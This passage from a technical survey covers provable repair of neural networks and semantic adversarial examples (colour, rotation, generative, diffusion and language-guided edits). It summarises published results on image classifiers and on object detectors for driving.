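where $J$ measures what the developer wants to keep low, such as the ordinary training loss. $X$ usually contains infinitely many inputs, so the program works through them indirectly:

1. A verifier searches $X$ for an input that violates the requirement.
2. If it finds one, the program adds it to a list of counterexamples.
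3. The repair step changes the weights until the network gives an acceptable output for everything on the list, while keeping $J$ low.
4. The verifier searches again. The loop ends when it proves that no violation remains.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains how a verifier can prove a property for infinitely many inputs. The verifier calculates a range that contains every output the network could produce. If the whole range is acceptable, the proof is complete. If not, the violation may be a false alarm, because the range also contains outputs the network never produces. The verifier then splits the problem into smaller parts and repeats the calculation until it has proved every part or found a real counterexample.

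An attack such as PGD can replace the verifier in the first step. It is usually faster, but when it finds nothing, a counterexample may still exist. Adversarial training is roughly this loop with an attack instead of a verifier, so it ends without proof that no counterexample remains.

### A worked example

Suppose a model computes the score $x_1+x_2-1$ from two inputs, and a positive score means "obstacle". The specification requires a positive score at every point whose coordinates each differ from those of $(1,\,0.5)$ by at most 0.3. These points form a square, with $x_1$ from 0.7 to 1.3 and $x_2$ from 0.2 to 0.8.

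Lowering either input lowers the score, so the worst point is the corner $(0.7,\,0.2)$:

$$0.7+0.2-1=-0.1$$

The verifier returns this corner as a counterexample. FGSM with $\epsilon=0.3$ would also find it, because it would lower both inputs by the full 0.3. The repair step changes the constant from −1 to −0.89, which raises the corner's score to +0.01. No other point in the square scores lower, so this one calculation proves that every point in the square meets the requirement.

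The repair did not require anyone to know what the corner represented. But the point $(0.5,\,0.3)$ lies outside the square and still scores −0.09. If it is also an obstacle, the model will miss it even though the proof remains correct. The repair can also introduce errors outside the square. The point $(0.3,\,0.65)$ used to score −0.05 and now scores +0.06, which is a false alarm if the road there is empty. The developer includes $J$ in the repair problem to limit such damage.

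### Does the loop always end?

One round was enough in the example because the verifier returned the worst violation. If it had returned the first one it found, say $(0.75,\,0.2)$, which scores −0.05, the loop would have needed another round. Raising that score to +0.01 would have set the constant to −0.94 and left the corner at −0.04.

Boetius and colleagues prove that such rounds can continue forever. In their example, the model computes $\theta-x$, which must not be negative for any $x$ from 0 to 1, so $\theta$ has to be at least 1. The repair step picks the smallest $\theta$ that fixes the counterexamples found so far. If the verifier returns 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2, $\theta$ takes the same values and never exceeds 1/2. If the verifier had returned the worst counterexample, $x=1$, a single repair step would have set $\theta$ to 1 and met the requirement.

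When the verifier always returns the worst violation, the repair loop must end for linear models and single neurons, because the worst violation can always be found at a corner of the input set and there are only finitely many corners. In a full network, the worst violation can lie anywhere in the set and can move when the weights change. Boetius and colleagues could not settle whether the loop always ends for full networks, but they found one with unbounded inputs for which it may not.

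In practice, none of the failed repairs appeared to be stuck in an endless loop. The program either ran out of time or could not remove the counterexamples it had already found. On the larger networks, stopping at the first violation was usually faster overall, because searching for the worst one took more time than it saved.

On a digit classifier, the fastest method in 70% of the 50 cases was to collect counterexamples with a form of PGD, a pixel attack, and call the verifier only when the attack found no more. So the inputs that critics object to can speed up a repair that ends in a proof. On the ACAS Xu networks, however, the same attack generally found no counterexamples, even though the networks violated their rule.

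### What do the proofs cost?

Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, remove counterexamples by resuming ordinary training with a penalty:

$$\lambda(\theta)+\sum_i \mu_i\,\max\!\big(0,\,-f_{\mathrm{sat}}(N_\theta(x_i))\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the original training loss and $x_i$ is a counterexample. If $x_i$ still violates the requirement after a round of training, the program doubles the weight $\mu_i$ of that counterexample. Boetius and colleagues used the same repair step. The table gives their results with a verifier that stops at the first violation. Accuracy after repair is the median over successful repairs.

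| Study and networks | What each proof covers | Successful repairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, ACAS Xu | Usually one safety rule | 28 of 36 | 99.5% agreement with the original network |
| Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, digits | Changes up to 0.03 to one image | 100 of 100 | 97.8% before, 96.0% after |
| Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Changes up to 0.03 to one image | 88 of 100 | 58.6% before, 69.6% after |
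| Boetius and colleagues, ACAS Xu | One safety rule | 34 of 34 | 99.5% agreement with the original network |
| Boetius and colleagues, digits | Changes up to 0.03 to 25 images | 50 of 50 | 97% before, 97.5% after |

In most cases, repair lowered accuracy only slightly, and the CIFAR-10 network became more accurate, probably because its repair included more training on the original data. But the networks are tiny by current standards. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, and the two digit classifiers have roughly 65,000 and 120,000.

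The image proofs also cover very little, because each applies only to the neighbourhoods of the pictures it lists, although a change of 0.03 is close to the common budget of 8/255. The median CIFAR-10 repair took 71 minutes to protect a single picture. When Bauer-Marquart and colleagues protected ten digits at once, median accuracy fell to 93.1%. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that their specifications for 25 digits are too small for practical use.

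A proof that a repaired network satisfies a rule also doesn't guarantee that the network still works in other respects. One of the 28 successful ACAS Xu repairs left a network that agreed with the original on only 14.5% of inputs. Boetius and colleagues got the same 14.5% agreement for that network with one way of finding counterexamples and 99.5% with another, though both repaired networks satisfied the rule.

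### Repair as a single calculation

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the loop. Many networks use neurons that pass on a positive signal and replace a negative one with zero. Such a network is made of linear pieces, and changing a weight alters both the slope of the pieces and the places where they meet, which makes the effect hard to calculate. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore make two copies of the network. The first stays fixed and determines which neurons are active. The second produces the output, and only its weights change. If the repair changes one layer by $\Delta$, the new output is exactly

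$$N'(x)=N(x)+J_x\,\Delta$$

where $J_x$ contains the rate at which each output changes with each weight. "The correct class must score highest" then becomes a set of linear inequalities in $\Delta$. A standard solver can find the smallest change that satisfies them, or prove that no change to that layer of the second copy will. For a continuous region of inputs, it is enough to check the corners of each linear piece, much as in the worked example. At the time, this was practical only for lines and flat slices through the input space.

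Sotoudeh and Thakur used the method on SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, and 752 unaltered photographs that such classifiers often get wrong. SqueezeNet had labelled 18.6% of them correctly. The solver found a repair that corrected all 752 in seven of the ten layers tried. Repairing the best layer lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points, compared with at least 13.4 points for ordinary fine-tuning. But they could not test whether the repair extended to similar photographs, because the 752 had no common feature that would define "similar". Although each photograph had an obvious meaning to a person, they could show only that the repair corrected those 752 labels.

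Their experiment with fog had a more general effect. A digit classifier with 88,010 weights got only 19.5% of foggy test digits right. The specification required the label to stay the same at every point on 100 lines, each running from a clear digit to a foggy version of it. Repairing the last layer raised accuracy on foggy test digits to 65.5% and lowered accuracy on clear digits by 5.9 percentage points. A person had to choose fog for the specification but did not have to inspect the points along the lines.

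Fine-tuning with well-chosen settings did better, raising accuracy by 60 points on foggy digits and lowering it by 3.2 points on clear ones. But it provided no proof, and with other settings it lowered accuracy on clear digits by 31.4 points. A developer who wants the best average accuracy in fog may therefore gain little from a provable repair.

### What sizes are feasible now?

The answer depends on whether the proof has to cover a whole region or a list of inputs. For regions, *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for a second copy of the network. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) then removed the need to list the region's corners. Its method calculates bounds on the output as a function of the new weights, and a solver chooses weights that keep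 those bounds acceptable. On problems from a verification competition, the method repaired all 423 networks that had to satisfy one property and 62 of 66 that had to satisfy several. The better of two older methods, with a verifier added, repaired 185 and 48. For large networks, including the language model BERT, the method changes only the last layers.

Proofs that cover only a list of inputs can be made for much larger networks. The largest model in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) is Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion weights. The same study repaired ResNet152, a large image classifier, using 1,000 noisy photographs. For each one, a heat map of the areas influencing the classifier's answer had to nearly match the map for the clean photograph. The guarantee covers only those 1,000 photographs. The repair took just under four hours and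 lowered accuracy from 78.3% to 77.4%.

These methods were still limited in 2026. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that exact verification works only for small and medium-sized models. *RepTran* (2026) tested a provable method on vision transformers, which timed out on five of nine benchmarks built from small photographs. A faster variant overfitted to the few dozen images used for the repair. *WARP* (2026) offers guarantees for language transformers by changing a single layer near the output. These experiments involve classifiers, controllers and language models, and a full-size object detector would be a harder case.

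### Who decides what counts as a fault?

A counterexample needs no meaning because the specification already defines the correct output for it. An engineer can judge whether the ACAS Xu rule about distant, slow aircraft is sensible. The five input numbers for which the network violates that rule are useful even if nobody can see why it failed there.

The specification is much harder to write for photographs. Nobody can define "all images that contain a pedestrian" as ranges of pixel values, so developers instead require the network to give the same label to every image close to one that people have already labelled. This requirement is precise, but it can be wrong. Tramèr and colleagues tested a provably robust digit network and found that it usually kept the old label when a person had turned one digit into another. A repair that enforced the same requirement would succeed, but it would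 teach the network those errors.

Software can help propose specifications. *Prophecy* (2025) looks for patterns of neuron activity that go with a particular output, and a repair tool called NNrepair uses them to determine the correct behaviour. These patterns come from the network's existing behaviour, so a person still has to judge whether that behaviour is right. Prophecy can make this judgement easier by connecting the patterns with features that people understand.

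It is therefore reasonable for critics to demand that the specification have meaning, but too strict to demand it of every counterexample. For example, a developer might require a detector to draw a box with an IoU of at least 0.50 around a labelled pedestrian at every fog density up to a chosen limit, even if the camera adds a little noise. Choosing the pedestrian, the fog and the noise limit takes knowledge of roads and cameras. If a search returns an image whose noise pattern nobody can describe, the developer can still use it for repair, because the correct box is already known.

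## How can an attack be limited to changes that a person could describe?

An attack makes only describable changes if it can alter only quantities named in advance, such as the density of fog or the angle of a car. The attacker searches over those quantities instead of pixel values. This works well for a few simple changes, such as colour and rotation. Researchers have used generative models to cover more complex changes, but these models can produce images that look unrealistic or no longer match their labels.

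### From pixels to parameters

Jain and colleagues, who altered street scenes, give a general recipe for converting a pixel attack into a semantic one:

1. Replace the perturbed image $x+\delta$ with a transformed image $\tau(x,\theta)$, where $\theta$ is a short list of parameters, such as an angle and a brightness. Setting $\theta$ to zero leaves the image as it was.
2. Limit the size of $\theta$ instead of the size of $\delta$.
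3. Use the chain rule to calculate how fast the loss rises with each parameter.

The pixel version of FGSM and the semantic one are then

$$\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\Big[\frac{\partial\tau}{\partial\theta}\Big]^{\top}\nabla_x L\Big)$$

Both attacks start from the same gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The semantic version multiplies it by $\partial\tau/\partial\theta$, the matrix of derivatives of each pixel value with respect to each parameter. The result is each parameter's effect on the loss, summed over all pixels.

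Suppose a grey picture has only three pixels, with values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the loss gradient is 3 for the first and −1 for each of the others. One parameter brightens all three by the same amount. The other raises the contrast by moving each value away from 0.5 in proportion to its distance from 0.5. The loss rises with them at the rates

$$\text{brightness: } 3-1-1=1 \qquad \text{contrast: } 0.4\times3+0\times(-1)+(-0.4)\times(-1)=1.6$$

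Both derivatives are positive, so semantic FGSM raises both parameters. With $\epsilon=0.05$, the loss goes up by about 0.05 × 2.6 = 0.13. Pixel FGSM with the same $\epsilon$ would brighten the first pixel and darken the other two, raising the loss by 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. The semantic attack is weaker because it can't brighten one pixel without affecting the others, but a person can describe its effect as making the picture slightly brighter and increasing its contrast.

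PGD can be adapted in the same way, except that the projection now keeps the parameters within their limits. These limits can depend on the picture. For example, a car must not slide off the road.

The angle of a car can't be adjusted directly in a photograph, so Jain and colleagues first use a network to turn the photograph into an editable description of the scene, with a map of its regions, codes for its textures, and the shape and position of each car. The attack changes that description, and a renderer turns it back into a picture. The chain rule requires a derivative at every stage, so they rewrote several ordinary image operations, such as rescaling, in a differentiable form.

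### Colours, rotations and shifts

Hosseini and Poovendran's colour attack on CIFAR-10 has only two parameters and uses no gradient. It represents each pixel by hue (its position on the colour wheel), saturation (how colourful it is) and brightness. Each try shifts the hue of the whole picture by a random amount and the saturation by a random amount from a range that starts small and widens with each try. Brightness stays the same to preserve the shapes. The search stops when the model misclassifies the picture or after 1,000 tries.

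The attack succeeded on the first try for more than 14% of the images. It reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 5.7%. A network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist small pixel changes in any direction reached only 8.4%, so that training gave little protection against a large change in colour.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, limited the attack to three parameters, a rotation of up to 30 degrees and horizontal and vertical shifts of up to roughly a tenth of the picture's width. They tried 775 combinations on each image and counted the image as correct only if the network got every combination right. An ordinary network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.0% to 31.4%. A single random combination lowered it to 63.4%, so such errors could occur without an attacker, for example when someone holds a camera at an angle.

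Following the gradient worked poorly for this search. After 200 gradient steps on the three parameters, the network was still 63.1% accurate, whereas trying ten random combinations and keeping the worst lowered its accuracy to 47.8%. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for several images and found that it rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so a gradient search usually stops at a low peak near its starting point. An attacker can avoid this problem by trying a grid of values for the three parameters, but a grid with ten values for each of ten parameters would need ten billion pictures, so larger sets of changes need a more efficient search.

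### Searching inside a generative model

A programmer can write a formula for rotating a picture but not for making a cat in it turn its head. An attacker can make changes like the head turn with a generative model, which turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. Similar vectors usually produce similar pictures, so the attacker can change the vector and use the model to generate the new picture.

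*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) took this approach. According to *AT-GAN* (2019), the attack starts from a random vector $z^0$, asks the generator $G$ for a picture of class $y_s$, and looks for the vector $z$ that minimises

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(|z_i-z_i^0|-\epsilon,\,0\big)-\lambda_2\log C\big(y_s\mid G(z,y_s)\big)-\max_{y\ne y_s}\log f\big(y\mid G(z,y_s)\big)$$

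The first term penalises any of the $m$ entries of the vector that moves by more than $\epsilon$. The second rewards pictures that an extra classifier $C$ still assigns to the requested class, and the third rewards a confident wrong prediction from the attacked network $f$. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance among the three terms.

This attack has no original photograph. It produces a generated natural adversarial example, whose correct label is the class the attacker asked for. The result is not necessarily semantic, meaning that a person could name the change, because the entries of a latent vector usually have no names. Changing one might turn the cat's head, lighten the wall behind it and lengthen its fur at once. The limit on $z$ keeps the picture close to something the generator can draw, but doesn't ensure that a person could say what changed.

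Newer attacks use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps, guided by a text prompt. A simple attack of this kind uses the attacked network's gradient to push the picture towards the wrong class at each step. Collins, French and colleagues (2025) report in *NatADiff* that this mostly produces an ordinary picture with a small pixel perturbation hidden in it, which is the kind of change the attack was meant to avoid. When they averaged ResNet-50's outputs over cropped, rotated and grey versions of each picture, the attack's success rate fell from 99.6% to 35.2%.

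Collins and colleagues changed the method in two ways. They compute the gradient from an average over several transformed copies of the picture, which weakens patterns that work only at exact pixel positions. They also steer the model partly towards a prompt that names both classes, such as "toilet paper and tiger". If $n(x_t)$ is the noise that the model would remove from the picture $x_t$ without a prompt, the steered version is

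$$n(x_t)+(1-\mu)\,\omega\,v_{\text{tiger}}+\mu\,\rho\,v_{\text{both}}$$

where $v_{\text{tiger}}$ and $v_{\text{both}}$ are the adjustments due to the two prompts. With the settings they used, $\omega=\rho=7.5$ and $\mu=0.2$, the tiger prompt has a weight of 6 and the joint prompt 1.5. The push from the network's gradient comes on top. The aim is a picture that people still see as a tiger but that contains some structure typical of toilet paper, because real misclassified photographs often contain features that a network associates with the wrong class.

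When the attack targeted the class with the most similar name, 99.3% of its pictures fooled ResNet-50. Averaging over transformed versions of each picture reduced its success rate only to 96.6%. Across nine classifiers, including ResNet-50, its success rate averaged 68.2%, compared with 17.6% for PGD. The pictures also fooled an adversarially trained ResNet 65.3% of the time.

Some of these errors probably come from the generator rather than the attack. Pictures from the simple diffusion attack look almost the same as the model's normal output, yet with random target classes, each of the other eight classifiers misclassified them between 26% and 35% of the time. The classifiers' average error of 5.7% on real photographs is therefore too low a baseline for generated pictures.

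The version that fools the most networks is not the one that looks most like real errors. Collins and colleagues used a standard measure of distance between sets of images to compare each set of pictures with ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult unaltered photographs. For attacks on ResNet-50, the distance was 77.3 with random target classes and 95.9 with similar ones. For the simple diffusion attack, the distances were 92.4 and 92.7, respectively. Similar targets may also produce less serious errors, such as confusing two breeds of dog.

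### Edits written in words

The latest approach makes the description itself the thing that the attacker searches for. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, combine a language model that can read images with an image editor that follows written instructions. For each photograph, the attack works as follows:

1. The language model writes three edits: one to the background, one to the weather or atmosphere, and one to the material or colour of surfaces. Its instructions forbid replacing the object or introducing the wrong class by name.
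2. The editor carries out each edit, and the attacked network returns its confidence in every class.
3. The program scores each edit by how close it came to causing an error.
4. It joins the best edit to the others one at a time, and keeps a combination only if the score improves.
5. If the network gives a wrong answer, the language model compares the edited picture with the original. It accepts the picture if the main object is intact and the scene is plausible. Otherwise it writes down the problem, and the search goes on.

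The score of an edit $p$ is

$$J(p)=\max_{c\ne y}F_c(x_p)-F_y(x_p)$$

where $F_c(x_p)$ is the network's confidence in class $c$ for the edited picture and $y$ is the correct class. Suppose snow leaves a network 50% confident that a bus is a bus and 40% confident that it is a lorry. The score is −0.10. If dusk alone scores −0.25 but snow at dusk scores +0.05, the program has found an error that neither edit caused alone.

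The attacker needs only the network's outputs, not its gradients. With at most 100 queries per image, the edits fooled ResNet-50 on 94.1% of images, and successful attacks took 9.1 queries on average. The success rate on seven other networks ranged from 77.9% to 97.7%, and the two highest rates were on adversarially trained networks.

Song and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions work on other photographs. They took the edits that had fooled a network on one set and applied them, unchanged, to 50 new photographs of each of 430 classes. ResNet-50 misclassified 49.5% of the new photographs when they were edited using descriptions from attacks on Swin, a transformer classifier. The average over 11 networks was 43.4%.

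Not all of those errors are due to the edits. Song and colleagues do not mention excluding photographs that the networks already got wrong, and the ordinary ImageNet network in Engstrom and colleagues' tests misclassified 24% of unaltered photographs. Descriptions from a simpler version of the attack, without the guided search, still produced an average error rate of 31.1%. The full attack's average was 12 points higher, but this difference may overstate the value of the search, because a class for which an attack found no description counted as zero, and the simpler version found descriptions for fewer classes.

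The carry-over still matters for repair. These edits produce a description that at least partly predicts which new images a network will get wrong, which studies of pixel perturbations had not done. A developer who learns that a detector often misses buses in snow at dusk knows what to photograph next. It is unknown whether training on the edited pictures would fix the errors, since Song and colleagues leave that to future work.

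### Should training on realistic errors improve accuracy?

There is a theoretical reason to expect more from realistic adversarial examples than from pixel perturbations. It relies on the data manifold, the small part of all possible images that looks like real data. Most arrangements of pixel values look like static, and photographs of cats fill only a tiny region of the possible images.

The argument starts from the claim that ordinary pixel perturbations move an image off the manifold, to places where the network has never had any training data. Adversarial examples also exist on the manifold, however, and an attacker can find them by searching only among pictures that a generator can draw:

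$$\max_{\|\zeta\|\le\eta} L\big(\theta,\,G(z+\zeta),\,y\big)$$

Here $\theta$ again stands for the network's weights, and $\eta$ is the largest allowed size of $\zeta$, the change to the latent vector. A wrong answer on such a picture is an ordinary generalisation error, like a mistake on a new photograph. Training on these pictures should therefore raise accuracy on new photographs, and a network can in principle be both robust and accurate. Experiments on synthetic data with a known manifold, and on small pictures of handwritten characters, clothes and faces, supported all these claims.

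Colour shifts and rotations allow a rougher test. The table compares ordinary networks with networks trained on transformed images. In "worst of ten" training, Engstrom and colleagues transformed each training image in ten random ways and trained on the version with the highest loss.

| Training images | Data | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random colour shifts | CIFAR-10 | 93.6% → 89.9% | 5.7% → 69.1% |
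| Random rotations and shifts | ImageNet | 76.0% → 66.0% | 31.4% → 32.9% |
| Worst of ten rotations and shifts | ImageNet | 76.0% → 76.1% | 31.4% → 52.8% |
| Worst of ten rotations and shifts | CIFAR-10 | 92.6% → 91.3% | 2.8% → 69.2% |
| Worst of ten rotations and shifts | Handwritten digits | 99.3% → 99.5% | 26.0% → 97.3% |

Training on the transformed images made most of the networks much more robust, but raised ordinary accuracy by 0.2 points at most. The results fit the weaker half of the argument better. Worst-of-ten training cost little or no accuracy, while a CIFAR-10 network in the same study that had trained on pixel perturbations was only 80.2% accurate on unaltered images. Robustness to these changes therefore doesn't have to conflict with accuracy. (The colour comparison is less reliable, because the 93.6% belongs to a network that Hosseini and Poovendran took ready-made.)

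A defender of the argument could fairly reply that these pictures weren't on the manifold, since neither study used a generator to keep its images realistic. Few real photographs show a violet frog, or a dog tilted by 30 degrees with black corners left by the rotation.

But the argument also has a gap, because accuracy depends on how common each kind of picture is. Suppose 1% of a detector's pictures show snow at dusk, and it gets 40% of those wrong and 5% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 5.35%. If training on snowy pictures halves the error rate on them but raises the rate on the rest to 6%, the overall error rate rises to 6.14%. Accuracy falls even though the snowy pictures were realistic and the errors on them were genuine. The developer might still prefer the new detector if errors in snow are more dangerous.

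An example also doesn't have to be realistic to raise accuracy. AdvProp and Det-AdvProp raised it with pixel perturbations, which are supposed to lie off the manifold. Being on the manifold makes it easier to say why an error matters, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for improving accuracy on ordinary images.

### Is the altered picture still valid?

A semantic attack can go wrong in ways that a tiny pixel change usually can't. The edit may change the correct label, or it may produce a scene that never occurs. The generator may also leave traces, such as smeared edges, that cause the error by themselves. Retraining on those images may then only teach the network to handle that generator's traces.

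The easiest safeguard is to limit the parameters of the change, such as the angle of a rotation. This works best when the safe range is obvious. A handwritten 6 turned by 30 degrees is still a 6, but turned by 180 degrees it becomes a 9. The right limit also depends on the task. Changing the hue of a traffic light from red to green doesn't affect the correct answer if a detector only has to find the light, but it does if the detector also has to report the colour.

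Limits are harder to set when the parameters have different units. Jain and colleagues tried several step sizes for each parameter, and three people looked at the results independently. They chose 0.25 for the weather and 0.01 for a car's rotation. Repeating the step more than six times produced unintelligible pictures, even though each step was small.

Limiting an attack's parameters doesn't reveal the artefacts that the change introduces. Rotating a picture leaves empty corners, which Engstrom and colleagues normally filled with black. To check that the errors weren't due to parts of the object being cut off, they first placed each picture on a larger black canvas. The ImageNet network did even worse, with 15.4% accuracy. But when they trained a network with black filling and tested it with mirrored filling, or the other way round, accuracy dropped significantly. The network had evidently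 learned, in part, to deal with one kind of filling.

People can check whether an altered picture still shows its true class, which a limit on the attack's parameters can't guarantee. Collins and colleagues showed 22 people 60 of their diffusion pictures and asked whether each contained the true class (91% of answers), the attacker's class (7%) or neither (2%). That is a good result for an attack, but 9% wrong labels is a lot for a training set. The task was also easier than it would be in practice, because the study used only 148 easily recognisable classes and people chose from given answers instead of naming the object. They judged only the class, not whether the scene was realistic.

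The risk of a changed label grows with the strength of the attack. With random target classes, raising $\mu$ from 0.2 to 0.5 increased average success across the nine classifiers from 56.8% to 69.5%. At the higher settings, however, some pictures contained both objects and others only the wrong one, so a success rate means little unless someone checks the pictures. Poor image quality can also inflate the rate. Attacks with random targets on ViT-H, a large transformer, had the highest average success, 73.2%, but Collins and colleagues acknowledge that visible artefacts had inflated this figure.

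Checking with another model scales better, but that model can make mistakes too. *AT-GAN* points out that pictures can satisfy the extra classifier in the latent-space attack without looking realistic to people, so the method still needs human evaluation. If the extra classifier shares a fault with the attacked network, it will also misclassify the pictures that reveal the fault, and the search will discard them. The remaining examples will then tend to show faults peculiar to one network, much like the examples that Nakkiran made by requiring ten other networks to stay correct. Hosseini and Poovendran object that another early method based on generative models produces natural-looking pictures that may belong to a different class from the original.

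Song and colleagues use the same language model to write the edits and to approve the resulting pictures, so if it fails to detect a problem in an instruction, it may also fail to detect it in the picture. They also report scores for similarity and image quality, but a picture can score well on both even if the edit has changed its correct label.

Another problem is that ImageNet gives each picture only one label. If an edit puts a dog on a sofa, a network that answers "sofa" hasn't clearly made a mistake. Between 0.9% and 6.5% of the edits named another ImageNet class, and Song and colleagues didn't count the attack as successful when the network chose that class. This rule doesn't cover objects that the editor adds on its own, such as a sofa that appears when the instruction is only to move the dog to "a cosy living room".

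A developer can separate the effect of an edit from the effect of the generator by also passing each picture through the generator unedited. The renderer used by Jain and colleagues distorted pictures slightly, so before the attack they retrained the detector on unedited pictures that had passed through it. Similarly, for a diffusion attack, a developer can generate the same scene without pushing it towards the wrong class and count the errors.

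Human checking may also take less time than it seems. Collins and colleagues needed about 103 seconds of computing for each picture, or 57 hours for a set of 2,000. At five seconds per picture, a person could check the whole set in under three hours.

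## Do semantic examples repair object detectors better than pixel perturbations?

Semantic examples are better at repairing the faults they expose, but there is little evidence yet that they improve a detector's performance on real photographs more than pixel perturbations do. The most direct comparison used the same renderer for its training and test pictures. Later studies tested on real scenes and mostly found that realistic attacks make better training data than unrestricted ones, with gains of about one to four points. None of them compared semantic examples with pixel perturbations in a camera-based detector.

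### Cars moved, turned and reshaped

Jain and colleagues ran the direct comparison in the first version of their paper on editing street scenes through a renderer. Their scenes came from Virtual KITTI, a set of computer-generated drives, and their detector was SqueezeDet, a small network designed for self-driving cars. The experiment ran as follows:

1. Pass every scene through the renderer unedited, and train SqueezeDet on the results.
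2. Attack the detector by changing the position, rotation and 3D shape of the cars. The changes are small enough that the original boxes still serve as correct answers.
3. Replace about a quarter of the training scenes with 1,547 altered ones, and train the detector further.
4. Repeat the retraining with 1,547 pixel perturbations instead.

The detector's mAP was about 86 on unaltered scenes and 57.78 on altered ones. Retraining on semantic examples raised mAP on the altered scenes to 72.76, recovering about half of the loss. Retraining on pixel perturbations instead lowered it slightly, from 57.78 to 56.7.

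This test favoured the semantic examples because it contained only semantic changes. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues tuned the detector on both kinds of example, one after the other, and tested it on both.

| Order of training | mAP on semantic examples | mAP on pixel perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel, then semantic | 73.8 | 7.65 |
| Semantic, then pixel | 65.7 | 75.15 |

The result depended largely on which examples came second in training. A detector trained on pixel perturbations and then on semantic examples had almost no resistance to pixel perturbations. The semantic repair lasted better. A detector trained in the reverse order still scored 8 points higher on altered scenes than the original detector. The two kinds of example therefore seem to expose mostly separate faults. Fixing both would probably require mixing the examples in one training run, as Winter and colleagues did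 with two pixel attacks.

The pixel training was also a weak version of the method, because it used a fixed set of examples and lacked the separate normalisation statistics of Det-AdvProp. The score of 56.7 is good evidence that adding a batch of pixel perturbations won't teach a detector to handle turned and reshaped cars, but weaker evidence against a stronger version of pixel training.

The size of the drop on ordinary scenes is uncertain because the two versions of the paper report different scores for the original detector. The retrained detector scored 84.73 on ordinary scenes, just over one point below the original 86. But in the revised version, *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019), the original detector scores 99.4 on ordinary scenes and 65.9 on altered ones, while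 the retrained detector still scores 72.76 on altered scenes. By those figures, retraining gained about 7 points on altered scenes and lost about 15 on ordinary ones. Recall on ordinary scenes also fell from 100% to 93.7%, so the retrained detector missed about one object in sixteen. For a braking system, those misses could easily outweigh the gain.

### Did the detector learn about cars or about the renderer?

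Every picture in this experiment came from the same renderer, so a better score could partly come from the detector learning that renderer's flaws. The first step guards against the distortions of plain rendering, but not against any that appear only when the program moves or reshapes a car. Thirty people rated the realism of edited pictures, and the street scenes averaged only 4.7 out of 10.

The pattern of failures fits both explanations. According to the revised version, no single change lowered mAP below 98.2, but moving and rotating the cars together lowered it to 82, and changing their shape as well lowered it to 65.9. The detector may be weak only when several unusual features coincide, or traces of the editing may cause the failures, since several edits leave more traces than one.

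The altered scenes were much easier for another detector, YOLOv3, which Jain and colleagues had trained on KITTI. Its mAP fell only from 91.28 to 87.50. Much of SqueezeDet's trouble with these scenes therefore came from the model or its training, not from the scenes being hard for detectors in general.

A repair can also fail against new examples of the same kind. Jain and colleagues checked this with classifiers that label rendered objects such as buses and helmets. They retrained each classifier on examples from one semantic attack and tested it with another. VGG-16 classified 95.5% of the examples correctly when the attack had targeted the original network, and 87.1% when it targeted the retrained one. For ResNet-50, the figures were 93.8% and 33.1%. Both repairs would have seemed to work if only the first test had been run. The detector's 72.76 appears to come from this easier kind of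 test, which uses examples made against the original network.

### Objects rebuilt from real appearances

*Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation* (Shetty, Fritz and Schiele, 2020) describes a program that removes one object from a real photograph and fills in the background. A generative network then redraws the object in the same pose but with a different appearance, and the program puts it back. The attack searches for an appearance that makes YOLOv3 miss or misclassify the object.

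The network represents an object as a map of its parts, with a list of numbers for the appearance of each part. An attack that could set these numbers freely would soon reach values for which the network draws nonsense. Shetty and colleagues therefore picked $n$ real objects of the same class as templates and allowed only mixtures of their appearances:

$$V_k=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{kj}V_{kj},\qquad \alpha_{kj}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{kj}=1$$

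$V_{kj}$ is the appearance of part $k$ in template $j$, and the attack adjusts only the weights $\alpha_{kj}$. Suppose one number describes how dark a dog's coat is, and three real dogs have the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the new dog has a value of 0.43. No choice of weights can produce a value below 0.2 or above 0.9.

Because each part has its own weights, the attack can combine the head of one animal with the body of another. The result can look odd even though each part is real. In one example, the attack gave a bird a brown head and a yellow circle on its body, and the detector detected a dog and a frisbee.

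Shetty and colleagues attacked about 37,000 images from COCO, giving the following scores at an IoU threshold of 0.50.

| Change | mAP |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2 |
| Appearance of one object | 62.4 |
| Appearance and position of one object | 59.5 |
| Appearance and position of two objects | 46.5 |

The starting score is high because the detector had trained on these photographs. A pixel attack confined to one object's bounding box, with a budget of 8/255, lowered mAP to 58.7, about as much as the single-object semantic attack did.

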